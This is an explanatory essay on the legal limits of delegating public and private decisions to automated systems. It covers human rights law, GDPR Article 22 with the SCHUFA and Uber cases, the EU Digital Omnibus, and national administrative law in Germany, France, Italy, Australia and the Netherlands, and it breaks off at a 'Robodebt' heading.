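# Delegating Decisions and Tasks from Humans to AI under Human Rights Law

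## What does it mean to delegate a decision to a machine, and what do human rights require?

Delegating a decision to an AI system means giving the system all or part of a decision or task that a person or office was responsible for. A welfare agency does this when it uses software to determine who qualifies for a benefit, and an employer does it when it uses software to sort job applications. The organisation that uses the system is the deployer, and the company that builds or sells it, often a different one, is the provider. The person affected by the decision usually has no say in the arrangement and may not know about it.

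Governments have delegated decisions to machines for decades. Langford (2020), in *Taming the Digital Leviathan*, notes that Norway was calculating housing benefits by fully automated means in 1972. Some automated systems have made serious mistakes. In 2019 Philip Alston, then the UN's special rapporteur on extreme poverty, reported 1,132 eligibility errors in Ontario, affecting US$101 million in payments, and half a million flawed debt notices that Australia had issued automatically to people on benefits. Langford discusses both cases but warns against cherry-picking. The Ontario errors were clear in 2015 but are hard to find in later audits, so the province may have repaired the software. Human officials can also be biased, lazy and arbitrary. Langford argues that the aim should be to minimise danger to people, whether from a machine or an official.

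Human rights law is fairly well suited to that aim. Its main treaties, the European Convention on Human Rights of 1950 and the two UN covenants of 1966, predate modern AI, but they require states to respect certain interests of the people under their authority, whatever tools their officials use.

### Four degrees of delegation

Suppose a tenant loses her job and claims housing benefit. The agency's software collects her tax, rent and household records, applies the eligibility rules and returns a result of "refuse" because her recorded income is above the limit. How much the agency has delegated depends on what it does with that result.

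At the lowest degree, the machine only gathers information. The official sees the assembled records, but no result from the machine, and works out the entitlement. At the second degree, called decision support, the machine recommends an outcome. The official sees "refuse" beside the records and decides whether to sign. At the third degree, the machine decides subject to review. The refusal letter goes out before anyone has looked at the file, and an official reopens the case if the tenant objects. At the highest degree, the machine decides alone. Nobody at the agency will look at the case, so the tenant can only go to an outside tribunal.

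All four versions can use the same eligibility software. An agency can also mix them, for instance by letting the software grant claims alone while an official reviews every proposed refusal. The lower degrees of delegation are not automatically safe. If the software has attached the salary of someone with the same name to the tenant's file, an official who works only from that file will refuse the claim in good faith, and the procedure will look entirely human.

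A procedure can also be more automated in practice than on paper. Wagner (2019), in *Liable, but Not in Control?*, calls a system "quasi-automation" when it is in substance fully automated but includes a human who approves the machine's outputs without examining them. In one of Wagner's cases, border searches, software uses airline passengers' booking records and social media data to score how likely they are to belong to some criminal group, and police officers choose whom to stop. The officers may in theory ignore a score, but Wagner doubts that they do, partly because police forces use the searches to calibrate the system. Wagner also cites an estimate from the EU's border agency that a guard has on average 12 seconds to judge whether a traveller is legitimate. This evidence is only suggestive, because the 12-second estimate is for ordinary border checks, not for handling a computer's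 lead, and Wagner relies on conversations with people who know the field for how the officers behave.

The measurements are firmer for self-driving cars. Wagner cites studies showing that a driver needs around 10 seconds to regain basic control from the automation and 30 to 40 seconds to regain adequate control, which is too long for most emergencies. Wagner concludes that the driver is there largely to reassure the public and to be liable after an accident.

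Something similar can happen in the benefits office. An official who must clear 200 proposed refusals in a seven-hour day has about two minutes for each, and the official's name is on every letter. Wagner worries that laws on purely automated decisions, such as Article 22 of the GDPR (the EU's data protection regulation), do not apply once a human is formally part of the process. If that is right, a deployer can avoid these laws by having someone approve the machine's decisions without reviewing them.

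### Who owes human rights duties

Human rights obligations fall primarily on states. The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report* (2024), a commentary on the 46-state organisation's AI treaty, restates the usual formula that each state must respect, protect and fulfil human rights. In the tenant's case, respecting rights means that the agency does not intrude on her privacy without justification or refuse her arbitrarily. Protecting them means that the state restrains others, such as a landlord who screens tenants by algorithm. Fulfilling them means that the state provides what the right depends on, here a working benefit system. The report calls this an obligation of result. States may choose their means, provided that the outcome conforms to their obligations, so an agency cannot defend a wrongful refusal on the grounds that it bought a reputable product.

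Public authorities also keep this duty when they contract the work out. Under the treaty, the rules for public authorities also cover private companies that act on their behalf, including a contractor that runs a public service.

Other companies have weaker obligations. The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, give every company a responsibility to respect human rights. A company should avoid causing or contributing to harm, investigate the risks in its own operations and help repair the damage it does. The word "responsibility" is deliberate, because the Principles are not a treaty and a rejected job applicant cannot sue an employer for breaching them. National and regional laws, such as equality statutes, the GDPR and the EU's AI Act, do create binding duties for companies. The same screening software may therefore be subject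 to strict rules in one country and almost none in another.

### When a state may limit a right

Some rights are absolute, which means that no aim can justify violating them. The prohibitions of torture and slavery are examples. Many of the rights that automated decisions affect are qualified, which means that a state may limit them if it can justify the limit. Examples include the rights to respect for private life and freedom of expression. The right to a fair hearing doesn't fit neatly into either group. The European Convention lists no general aims for which a state may restrict it, yet courts accept limits on parts of it, such as deadlines for bringing a claim.

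The test for limiting a qualified right is much the same across the treaties. In the Council of Europe's version, written about national security work, activities must have a basis in law, respect the essence of the right, and be necessary and proportionate in a democratic society. The test also applies to ordinary administration. If the housing agency now wants to scan every claimant's bank records and give each claimant a fraud score, its plan must pass the test because this plainly interferes with private life.

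The agency first needs a legal basis. An internal memo or a purchase contract is not enough, because people must be able to find the rule and foresee roughly how it could affect them. The agency also needs a legitimate aim, which is rarely an obstacle because the European Convention accepts both the prevention of crime and the economic well-being of the country.

Necessity is harder to establish. The agency has to show that the scan would help to find fraud and that a less intrusive method, such as comparing declared income with tax records, would not work about as well.

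The last requirement is proportionality in the narrow sense, which means the gain must be worth the harm. Suppose 100,000 people claim the benefit and 1,000 of them cheat. A system that catches 90% of the cheats and wrongly flags 5% of the honest claimants will flag 900 cheats and 4,950 honest people, so about 85% of those it flags will have done nothing wrong. A court might well accept the scheme if a flag means that an official asks for one more payslip, but the same error rate is much harder to defend if a flag stops the rent money until the claimant has proved her innocence.

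The test applies to the interference with the right. Automation is not in itself an interference, but it often changes the size of one. Software can read everybody's files, where an investigator can read only a few in a day, and a fault in the software repeats across all of them. The degree of delegation also matters because it determines how far an error spreads before anyone can stop it.

### Hearing, reasons, remedy and equal treatment

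Other rights concern how the decision is made. A person affected should have a hearing, which in an administrative case may only mean a real chance to put her side to a person or process that can take it into account. The tenant whose file contains a namesake's salary needs that chance. She should also receive reasons specific enough for her to find and correct a mistake, such as "your recorded income for March is above the limit" rather than "your score was too low." Langford lists the loss of reasons among the main objections to automated judging, along with intellectual property claims that keep some algorithms secret.

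If the decision was wrong, she has a right to an effective remedy. A Council of Europe report defines a remedy as effective if it can directly put the situation right, and accessible if it has enough procedural safeguards to be meaningful to the person using it. According to the same report, people may never learn that an AI system played a part, in which case they have no reason to complain about it.

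The ban on discrimination applies throughout. Under the usual legal test, a state may not treat people less favourably on a protected ground, such as sex or ethnic origin, without an objective and reasonable justification. Software can break this rule without using the protected characteristic. A fraud score that is higher for certain postcodes will mostly affect an ethnic minority if that minority lives there. The Council of Europe traces such bias to several sources, including developers' assumptions, unrepresentative training data and the setting in which an organisation uses the system. It also includes automation bias, the tendency of people to follow a machine's advice even when other evidence shows it is wrong. On this view, a human reviewer can also let discrimination through.

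### What the Council of Europe's AI treaty adds

The Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which the Council of Europe (2024) opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024, is the first binding international treaty on AI. Its drafters wanted existing human rights to remain protected when an AI system is involved, rather than to create new ones, and most of what the treaty adds is procedural.

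The treaty requires states to ensure that deployers document systems which could significantly affect human rights, and that the people affected get enough information to contest a decision. States must also provide an effective way to complain to a competent authority. These duties cover decisions that a system has made or "substantially informed", so an official's signature does not exempt a quasi-automated decision. However, each state may define "substantially informed" for itself, and a narrow definition would remove much of this protection. The treaty also requires repeated assessment of risks to human rights, testing before first use where appropriate, and notice, where the context calls for it, that people are dealing with a machine. It does not ban any uses itself, but states must consider whether some need a ban or a moratorium.

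The treaty does not cover national defence, and states need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. Each state chooses whether to apply the treaty's principles and obligations to private companies or to take "other appropriate measures". According to the declarations in the Dutch government's treaty database (Overheid.nl, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*), Norway will apply the obligations to companies, the EU will do so through its AI Act, and Ukraine has opted for other measures.

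The treaty is not yet in force. It can take effect only after five ratifications, at least three of them from member states of the Council of Europe, and a further wait of at least three months. On 23 October 2026 the Overheid.nl database listed 21 signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan, but only one ratification, deposited by the EU on 15 May 2026. The EU is not a member state of the Council of Europe, so its ratification does not count towards the three. The treaty could not take effect before February 2027 even if all the missing ratifications had arrived the next day. For now the tenant has to rely on older human rights treaties and on national and EU law.

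The new treaty does not give people a right to have a human look at their case. Amoroso (2026), in *Human oversight as a procedural safeguard*, traces how that right was dropped during the negotiations. A preparatory paper of 2021 called for a mandatory right to human review of public-sector decisions that an AI system takes or informs. The first draft, in June 2022, contained a right of this kind, but it was gone by July 2023. An obligation to offer contact with a human, where appropriate, was gone by that December. The negotiators met behind closed doors, but some accounts blame the United States, which reportedly opposed any binding language on human involvement. The explanatory report still mentions human oversight, as something that effective safeguards "should, for instance, include". As Amoroso concedes, "should" does not create an obligation, and the report states that it is not an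 authoritative interpretation of the treaty.

Amoroso argues that states may owe such oversight anyway. The European Court of Human Rights requires them to adopt rules that minimise foreseeable risks to human rights, a doctrine developed around hazardous industry and environmental threats. On this argument, an AI system that helps to decide about people's rights is also a foreseeable risk, and a human can often catch its errors because people and machines fail in different ways. The argument has the advantage of not depending on the new treaty's ratification, but it relies on an analogy between industrial hazards and software. A duty to contain a risk also normally leaves the state free to choose how. Human review would be compulsory only if nothing else protected people equally well, which depends on how often reviewers catch the machine's mistakes.

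## When does data protection law forbid a decision by machine alone?

People in the EU already have something close to a right to a human decision, although it has large exceptions. Article 22 of the GDPR gives a person the "right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on her. The rule binds companies as well as public authorities, so it covers banks, employers and online platforms that have no direct duties under human rights treaties. A separate directive covers police work against crime.

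Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, traces the restriction on decisions by machine alone to a French law of 6 January 1978, which barred courts from basing any decision that involved assessing someone's behaviour on automated processing alone. An EU directive of 1995 extended the restriction beyond the courts. The GDPR, which has applied since 25 May 2018, kept it in Article 22 and added explicit references to profiling, the automated use of personal data to assess or predict things about a person, such as her reliability or health. The directive had also turned the French ban into a right of the individual, and that change of wording later caused a dispute about whether the deployer or the person affected has to act first.

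### When the rule applies

Article 22 applies only if there is a decision, it is solely automated, and it has legal or similarly significant effects. A legal effect is a change in someone's rights or contractual status. Rijo gives the refusal of a social benefit as an example, so the effects are easy to establish for the tenant who claims housing benefit. The wording of Article 22 also covers favourable decisions, so an agency that lets software grant claims by itself needs a justification for that too.

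"Similarly significant" effects are harder to define. The GDPR's preamble gives two examples, the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human intervention. Applicants have no right to a loan or a job, but losing the chance of one can matter to them as much as losing a benefit. According to Rijo, most online advertising does not have such effects.

The rule covers only decisions that are "solely" automated, but a deployer can't escape it just by adding a human. The Article 29 Working Party, a group of EU data protection authorities that has since become the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), wrote in its 2017 guidelines that the human involvement must be meaningful, "not a token review". If the official at the benefits office signs every proposed refusal without opening the file, the decision is still solely automated.

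This partly answers Wagner's worry that a deployer can avoid Article 22 by having someone approve the machine's output. Proof remains a problem, because the tenant sees a letter with an official's name at the bottom and cannot tell how long the official spent on her file.

### When a score is itself the decision

The remaining condition, that there must be a decision, is harder to apply when two organisations share the work. Suppose a credit agency calculates a score and a bank refuses the loan. The agency can say that it only supplied a score, and the bank can say that one of its employees decided. If both are right, nobody has taken a solely automated decision, even though the score determined the outcome.

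The Court of Justice of the EU closed most of this gap on 7 December 2023 in the SCHUFA case (C-634/21). SCHUFA, a large German credit agency, had given a bank a poor score for a woman who wanted a loan, and the bank turned her down. When she asked how it had calculated the score, SCHUFA explained its method in general terms, kept the weighting of the factors secret and argued that the decision was the bank's. The Court held that calculating the score can itself be an automated decision if the bank or landlord that receives it "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, the bank almost always refused a loan when the score was poor.

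The judgment puts the duty to explain a score on the agency, because the Court was concerned that people would otherwise have no protection. The bank usually doesn't know how the score came about and so cannot explain it, and without the ruling the agency, which does know, would have no duty to.

Rijo summarises the ruling as bringing credit agencies, and not only lenders, under Article 22. The reasoning seems to apply beyond credit to companies that sell fraud scores to welfare agencies or rankings of job applicants to employers. The legal status of a score depends on what the customer does with it, which is awkward for the companies that sell them. An agency that sells the same score to ten landlords may be making automated decisions for the eight who always follow it but not for the two who treat it as one factor among several.

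The Court set no percentage at which reliance becomes "strong". How often an official agrees with the software would be a poor test by itself, because the rate can be almost the same whether or not the official is deciding anything. An official who reads every file may agree with accurate software 98% of the time, while one who reads nothing and simply accepts its output will agree 100% of the time.

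### Exceptions and safeguards

A solely automated decision with significant effects is still lawful if it is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has given explicit consent.

Businesses care most about the contract exception, which covers only decisions that are "necessary" for a contract. On a strict reading, automation that is merely cheaper or more convenient does not qualify, so the deployer has to show why people could not reasonably do the job. The Working Party accepts in its guidelines that an employer with tens of thousands of applications for one post may need software to sift out the irrelevant ones, but an employer with thirty would find that hard to argue.

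For the tenant, authorisation by law is the only realistic exception. She has no contract with the housing agency, and her consent would hardly be free if refusing meant going without the money for her rent. The agency therefore needs a law that permits the automated decision and lays down suitable measures to protect her.

Where a deployer relies on a contract or on consent, the GDPR sets the minimum safeguards itself. The person must be able to obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision. In terms of the four degrees of delegation, the machine may make the initial decision, but a human must be able to review and change it if the person asks. The deployer must also tell people that it makes automated decisions and give them meaningful information about the logic involved.

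Stricter conditions apply to decisions based on special categories of data, such as health or ethnicity. The deployer needs either the person's explicit consent or grounds of substantial public interest, as well as suitable safeguards. Needing the decision for a contract is not enough, so a life insurer cannot let software accept or reject customers based on their medical records just because it has to assess customers before offering a policy.

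### A prohibition or a right to object?

The wording of Article 22 leaves open whether it prohibits automated decisions or only gives people a right to refuse them. If it is a prohibition, a deployer needs an exception before it automates any decision. If it is only a right to refuse, the deployer may automate as it likes until someone objects, and then has to address only that person's case. This matters in practice because people who don't know that software decided their case will not object.

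The Working Party read Article 22 as a prohibition, and the structure of the article supports that reading. If an automated decision were lawful whenever the person did not object, no deployer would need explicit consent. A right to object would also add little to the safeguards, which already allow people to ask for human intervention. The weaker reading, that Article 22 only gives people a right to object, has some support too. The article uses the word "right", and it is in the GDPR's chapter on the rights of the individual, alongside the rights to see one's data or have it erased, which people have to exercise themselves.

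The Court of Justice took the same view in SCHUFA. It described the rule as a prohibition in principle, which a deployer can infringe even if the person affected has not invoked it. That should settle the question unless the text changes.

### The Uber case

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000, mainly for breaking this prohibition. *Uber fined 825 million euros over automated suspensions* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that only Meta has received a larger GDPR fine, of €1.2 billion.

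The case began when 171 Uber drivers in France complained to the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights organisation, which submitted their complaints to the French data protection authority. The Dutch authority had to lead the investigation because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands. It examined Uber's conduct between 2018 and 2022.

The EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* reports the authority's finding that Uber's software temporarily deactivated a driver's account when Uber suspected fraud or customers rated the driver too low. If the ratings stayed low, the software deactivated the account permanently. In both cases, the driver lost all income from Uber while the account was closed. The authority also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about these automated decisions, which is a separate breach of the GDPR.

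Stanciuc's two examples of what the software treated as fraud are taking unnecessary detours to raise the fare and accepting trips without meaning to complete them. Identifying either one requires a judgement about the driver's intentions. A detour around an accident may look much like a dishonest one in the location data, and a person who asked the driver could often tell the difference before the driver lost a day's work.

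The authority objected that Uber cut drivers off without a person first looking at their cases. Monique Verdier, the authority's deputy chair, said that a computer "should not make decisions on its own that have major consequences". The authority did not object to ratings or fraud checks as such. Rijo (2026) points out in *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* that the GDPR allows a company to score its drivers and to deactivate them.

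Uber strongly disagrees, saying that its suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it has never automated a permanent deactivation. The second claim is factual, and Uber's own records ought to show whether a person approved each permanent deactivation. The claim about brief suspensions raises a legal question that may be harder. A driver who normally earns €120 a day loses little in a one-hour suspension but €600 in a five-day one. If the effect has to be significant, a court may have to decide how long a driver must be without work before Article 22 applies.

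GDPR fines of this kind have a ceiling of 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. Uber's turnover in 2025 was about €44.5 billion, so by Rijo's calculation the maximum fine was about €1.78 billion and the actual fine was 46% of that. The authority has not published the number of drivers affected. Its summary also does not divide the fine between the automated decisions and the missing information, so outsiders cannot tell how much was for the breach of Article 22 alone. It may also matter that this was the authority's fourth fine against Uber, according to Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026).

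Uber has since stopped the practices and has appealed. There was no final judgment when the EDPB published its summary on 8 October 2026. Whatever the courts decide, enforcement was slow. The decision came more than three and a half years after the conduct ended, and the drivers got that far with the help of an organisation that could take their complaints to a regulator.

### Britain and California start from permission

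The United Kingdom kept the GDPR's rule when it left the EU but has largely reversed it. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the British version with four new articles, which took effect on 5 February 2026. As Rijo explains, organisations may now take significant decisions by automated means as long as they provide safeguards. Restrictions remain on decisions that use special categories of data.

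A British lender can therefore use software alone to refuse loans without first showing that this is necessary. It must tell applicants about such decisions, let them respond, provide human intervention on request and allow them to contest the result. Under the new articles, a decision still counts as solely automated if no human was meaningfully involved, so a British deployer cannot avoid these safeguards by adding a token reviewer.

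How much the applicant loses depends on what the lender was allowed to do before. Suppose that the software wrongly refuses 500 people and 5% of them ask for a review. A human will look at 25 cases, and the other 475 people will go without the loan. This is the result in Britain, and also in the EU if the lender can rely on the contract exception, because a human then steps in only on request. If no exception applies, a person in the EU must be meaningfully involved in all 500 decisions before they go out, while applicants in Britain still have to ask for a review.

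California's privacy regulator finalised rules on "automated decisionmaking technology" in July 2025, and businesses must comply from 1 January 2027, according to Rijo. The rules cover important decisions in areas such as lending, housing, education, employment and health care. Businesses will have to notify people before using the technology and, subject to exceptions, let them opt out. One exception is for businesses that offer an appeal to a human who can overturn the decision. The opt-out is close to the reading of Article 22 that the Court of Justice rejected, in which the right protects only people who use it, but the advance notice makes people more likely to know they have the right. The rules do not apply to public agencies, so they would not help a Californian whose benefit claim was refused by a state computer.

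### The proposal to rewrite Article 22

The EU may loosen its own rule. On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws, including the GDPR. The proposed Article 22, reprinted in *Analysis of the proposed changes to the GDPR, article by article* by the digital rights network EDRi, removes the "right not to be subject" to automated decisions. Instead, a decision with significant effects "may be based solely on automated processing" only where one of the three exceptions applies. The contract exception would apply even if a human could have taken the same decision.

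EDRi's *GDPR position Omnibus* (2026) objects that the first change turns a prohibition with limited exceptions into a permission with conditions. The two are logically equivalent, since "only where" rules out everything else, and the Commission's wording might end the argument that people have to object first. The change could still weaken protection, because courts tend to read exceptions to a right narrowly and might read the conditions of a permission more broadly. People would also lose a plainly worded right they could quote to a bank or an employer.

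The change to the contract exception matters more. A lender that receives 40,000 applications a month would need about 6,700 hours of work, or around 45 full-time staff, to spend ten minutes on each. At present it has to explain why it cannot reasonably employ them. Under the proposal it would only have to show that it needs a decision on each application before it can make a contract, which is true of every lender. The same reasoning would probably cover most insurance and much recruitment. A platform in Uber's position could also argue that it needs to suspend suspected fraudsters to perform its contracts, even if its employees could check each case first. It would still have to inform its drivers and give them a human review on request.

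The Commission justifies the change on grounds of legal certainty. In its explanatory recital, which the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026) reproduces, it describes the looser contract test as a clarification and adds that a deployer with several equally effective automated methods should use the least intrusive one. A company that designs an instant loan cannot be sure in advance whether a court will agree that automation was necessary, and many customers would rather have an answer in seconds than wait three days for an employee to decide. But the proposal removes the uncertainty by resolving nearly every doubtful case in the deployer's favour.

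Industry groups have mostly argued for the package as a whole. *Keep the Digital Omnibus true to its promise* (2026), from the European data and marketing federation FEDMA, presents it as simplification that would allow European technology companies to build and grow. It urges the Council, which represents the member states' governments, not to sacrifice competitiveness for a quick agreement. *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026), a law-and-economics commentary from Truth on the Market, complains that the Council's drafts moved much of the reform from the binding text into recitals and guidance. Both argue about the burden of EU regulation in general, and neither shows that the present Article 22 has stopped anyone from offering a useful service.

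The EU's data protection authorities have been milder than EDRi. In February 2026 the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions, adopted a joint opinion on the package. According to the EDPB's press release on the opinion, *Digital Omnibus*, they strongly urged lawmakers to reject a narrower definition of personal data. The press release later lists the changes to automated decisions among those that need "fine-tuning", which the authorities wanted clarified so that they would be "meaningful and legally sound".

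They had some reason to ask. The Commission's text merges the first two paragraphs of Article 22 but leaves the third unchanged. The third paragraph, which contains the right to human intervention, would therefore refer to exceptions in a second paragraph that no longer exists. A court would no doubt work out what the Commission meant, but this is an odd flaw in an amendment meant to provide legal certainty.

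### What the governments have done with it

The Council's first draft, of 20 February 2026, seemed to drop the redesign of Article 22, and EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed this. The compromise draft of 21 May, the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), restored the "right not to be subject" to automated decisions and repaired the safeguards paragraph. But it appears to have kept the looser contract test, since its recital still states that a deployer may automate a decision that a human could also take. A bank or an insurer would have gained most of what the Commission offered, although the wording looks much like the old rule.

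The Council of the EU's *Presidency Note* (2026) presented a fourth version of the draft in June, and the governments were due to agree by the end of that month. *Digital Omnibus*, by the Czech technology association AAVIT, reports that Germany and seven other states then asked for more time.

The Council agreed its position on 21 October 2026. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it, according to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026). The Council kept the existing definition of personal data, which had been the authorities' main demand. Its treatment of Article 22 is less clear. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* covers personal data, AI training, cookies and the reporting of security incidents, but does not mention automated decisions. The May draft therefore indicates what the governments were prepared to accept, but does not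 prove what they adopted.

The European Parliament seems less willing to change the rule. MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026) reports that a joint draft by Parliament's civil liberties and industry committees largely preserves the safeguards on automated decisions. Parliament is expected to agree its position in February 2027, before it can negotiate a final text with the Council. The present Article 22 applies in the meantime. Even the Commission's version would change little for the tenant, because her case depends on whether a law authorises the housing agency to let its software decide, and the Omnibus would not change that exception.

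## When may a public authority let a machine use its legal powers?

Article 22 of the GDPR binds both banks and benefits agencies, but an agency must also consider whether the law lets it delegate its powers to software. A bank may choose its customers in any way the law does not forbid, while an agency has only the powers that statutes give it. A statute usually gives a power to a particular office-holder, so if the law allows "the director" to write off a debt, the director may not be free to let software do it.

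Two long-standing rules of administrative law limit when an authority may let a machine use its powers. An official may pass a power on only as far as the statute allows, because the legislature chose who should hold it. An official with discretion, meaning a legal choice between outcomes, must also be willing to consider each case on its merits. An official who follows a fixed formula regardless has, in legal terms, "fettered" that discretion. Suppose the housing agency has overpaid the tenant by €900 and may waive repayment in cases of hardship. A program that waives every debt under €500 and no others fetters that discretion, even if the director personally approved the program, because nobody considers whether repaying €900 would leave this tenant without food.

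### Germany, France and Italy

Germany has the simplest rule. According to the legal scholars Ludwigs and Velling, section 35a of its Administrative Procedure Act has allowed fully automated administrative decisions since 1 January 2017. Lexmea's online edition of the Act, *Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*, shows that the section applies only if a legal provision permits the automation and the authority has neither discretion nor a "margin of assessment", meaning latitude in judging whether the facts satisfy a legal condition, such as whether a candidate is suitable for a post. One such provision, Gesetze Bayern's *§ 10a Vollständig automatisierter Erlass von Bescheiden*, lets broadcasters issue notices for the household public broadcasting fee entirely by machine, again only where there is neither discretion nor a margin of assessment.

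Under a rule like this, software could calculate the tenant's housing benefit but could not decide on the hardship waiver. A court can apply the test largely by reading the statute, without studying the software. But the test covers only full automation, so section 35a does not apply if an official signs whatever the software proposes. The test also bars software from making routine discretionary decisions over which no sensible official would hesitate. A rival view in Germany is that software should be allowed to make those decisions, and that a person is needed only when there may be special circumstances.

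France allows more automation but attaches stricter conditions. In 2018 its parliament allowed individual administrative decisions to be fully automated, and opponents argued before the Constitutional Council that authorities would be giving up their power of judgement. The Council disagreed, reasoning that an authority keeps that power if it defines the rules and criteria in advance and the software only applies them to the individual. An authority may therefore exercise its judgement once, when it writes the rules, whereas German law would keep a person involved in every case.

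The Council relied on several safeguards. The authority must tell the person that an algorithm produced the decision and, on request, explain its main features. If a legally protected secret prevents that explanation, the authority may not rely on the algorithm alone. The person can appeal to the authority, which must then decide without relying solely on the algorithm. The algorithm may not use sensitive data, such as data on health or ethnic origin. The authority must also understand the software well enough to explain clearly and in detail how it handled the person's case. The Council concluded that an authority may not rely solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the authority's control and validation.

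A program that adjusts itself every night in response to new cases would fail this test. A model that engineers train, test and then freeze does not revise its own rules, but it could still fail if nobody can explain in detail how it treated a particular person.

Italy's Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, took a similar approach in cases about schoolteachers. The education ministry had used an algorithm to assign teachers to posts, sending some to distant provinces against their stated preferences. In April 2019 the court held that an authority must exercise its discretion when it designs the software, and that judges must be able to review the rule the software applies. In December 2019 it added that authorities could in principle use algorithms for discretionary decisions too, provided that a human can check the result and confirm or overturn it.

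### When nobody has reached a conclusion

An Australian case raised the more basic question of whether a computer-generated letter is a decision at all. Joseph Pintarich owed the tax office about A$1.16 million, including about A$335,000 in interest, which he asked it to waive. Tax law gave that power to the Commissioner of Taxation, who had delegated it to a deputy. An official handled the request in the deputy's name, typing some details into a template for bulk letters and sending the result without reading it. The letter offered to accept A$839,115.43 by 30 January 2015 as a "payout figure" that included interest. Relying on the letter, Pintarich borrowed money and paid on time. The tax office later told him that it had issued the letter in error and that he still owed interest.

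In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), two of the three judges of the Federal Court of Australia sided with the tax office. They accepted that Pintarich had read the letter naturally, but held that a decision of this kind needs both "a mental process of reaching a conclusion" and an outward expression of that conclusion. The official had not reached any conclusion about the interest. Justice Kerr dissented, arguing that the legal concept of a decision has to adapt to technology and that an agency should not be able to disown a letter because its official had meant something else. The Tax Institute (2018) reports that the High Court refused to hear a further appeal.

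The majority did not say that a decision always requires a human conclusion. It called the circumstances "quite unusual" and accepted that its test might not suit every issue. If a human conclusion were always required, an agency could withdraw a fully automated approval whenever it noticed a mistake in the recipient's favour. A fully automated refusal might not be a decision either, which could leave the tenant with nothing to appeal against.

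Legislation can authorise a public authority to let a machine use its legal powers. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026), written for Australian officials who commission new laws, states that a system needs express legislative authority to make a decision under a statute. The law must also name an office-holder with ultimate responsibility, usually by treating the machine's decision as that person's own. The Attorney-General's Department's *Use of automated decision making by government* counted 46 instances of Australian primary legislation that authorise automated decisions, some of which provide only that authority.

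### Turning a discretion into rules

On 19 August 2026, Australia's Parliament amended the law on the National Disability Insurance Scheme, which pays for support for people with permanent and significant disabilities (NDIS Commission, *Parliament passed NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Act 2026*, 2026). The scheme's agency handles more than 660,000 claims a day. According to the Australian Government's *Revised Explanatory Memorandum* (2026), the agency's chief executive may use software even for decisions that involve discretion or evaluative judgement, which German law does not allow.

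The chief executive must first publish a procedure that lists objective circumstances and the outcome that always follows from each. For example, the answer is yes if circumstance A, B, C or D is present, and no if E, F, G or H is present. A case that fits none of them goes to a human. The memorandum's example is a claim for inexpensive equipment that is on an approved list and consistent with the person's existing plan. The law treats the result as the chief executive's own action, and the chief executive may replace it if it is wrong.

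This works well for approvals. Refusals are harder, because a case can match circumstance E and also have an important feature that nobody thought to list. The software will refuse such a case without sending it to a human, because the referral rule covers only cases that match no listed circumstance.

Brennan, Sacher and Santow (2026), in *Inquiry into the National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment*, told a Senate committee that explicit permission to automate discretionary decisions was, to their knowledge, unprecedented in Australian law. They wanted a general ban on automating such decisions, with an exception for those that clearly benefit the person affected. Machines could still have made the easy approvals, but doubtful refusals would have gone to people. The Australian Government's *Final changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations)* (2026), a summary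 of the late Senate amendments, lists no such change.

Brennan and colleagues also describe an assessment tool for aged care. A human assessor is involved in every case but has no discretion and must accept the tool's result. By March 2026 people had made 834 requests for review.

### SyRI and the airline passengers

A system with a clear legal basis must still meet the conditions for limiting a right. A Dutch statute authorised SyRI, a government system that combined records from tax, benefits, housing and other authorities to find people who might be committing fraud. If someone's data matched the risk model, SyRI produced a report and an authority could investigate that person. Civil society organisations sued, and on 5 February 2020 the District Court of The Hague held that the legislation violated the right to respect for private life.

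The court accepted that fighting welfare fraud was a legitimate aim and that the state could use new technology for it. It ruled against SyRI because the law did not strike a fair balance between that aim and people's privacy. The government had kept the risk model and its indicators secret, so neither the people affected nor the court could check whether a report was justified. The court also saw a danger of discrimination, since the authorities had used SyRI only in so-called problem neighbourhoods.

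The court did not decide whether a risk report was an automated decision under Article 22. Its reasoning therefore also matters for systems that only select people for an official to investigate, which a deployer may describe as decision support. But the court did not declare such profiling unlawful in itself, and a government that published its indicators and allowed independent checks would have a stronger case.

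The Court of Justice of the EU examined a comparable system in case C-817/19, decided on 21 June 2022. An EU directive requires airlines to hand over passengers' booking data, which national units automatically compare with police databases and with "pre-determined criteria" for terrorism and serious crime. Wagner doubted that officers ever ignore a score in border searches of this kind. In 2018 and 2019, human review found that at least five out of six people selected by the automated checks were false matches.

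The Court upheld the directive but read it narrowly. A person must review each match individually, by non-automated means, before the unit passes it on. The Court also ruled out self-learning systems that can change the assessment criteria without human intervention or review. It reasoned that such criteria would not be "pre-determined", as the directive requires, and that opaque software could prevent passengers from understanding why the system had selected them and from challenging this in court. The requirement for pre-determined criteria is specific to this directive, but an opaque system would create the same difficulty for a tenant contesting a fraud score.

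### Robodebt

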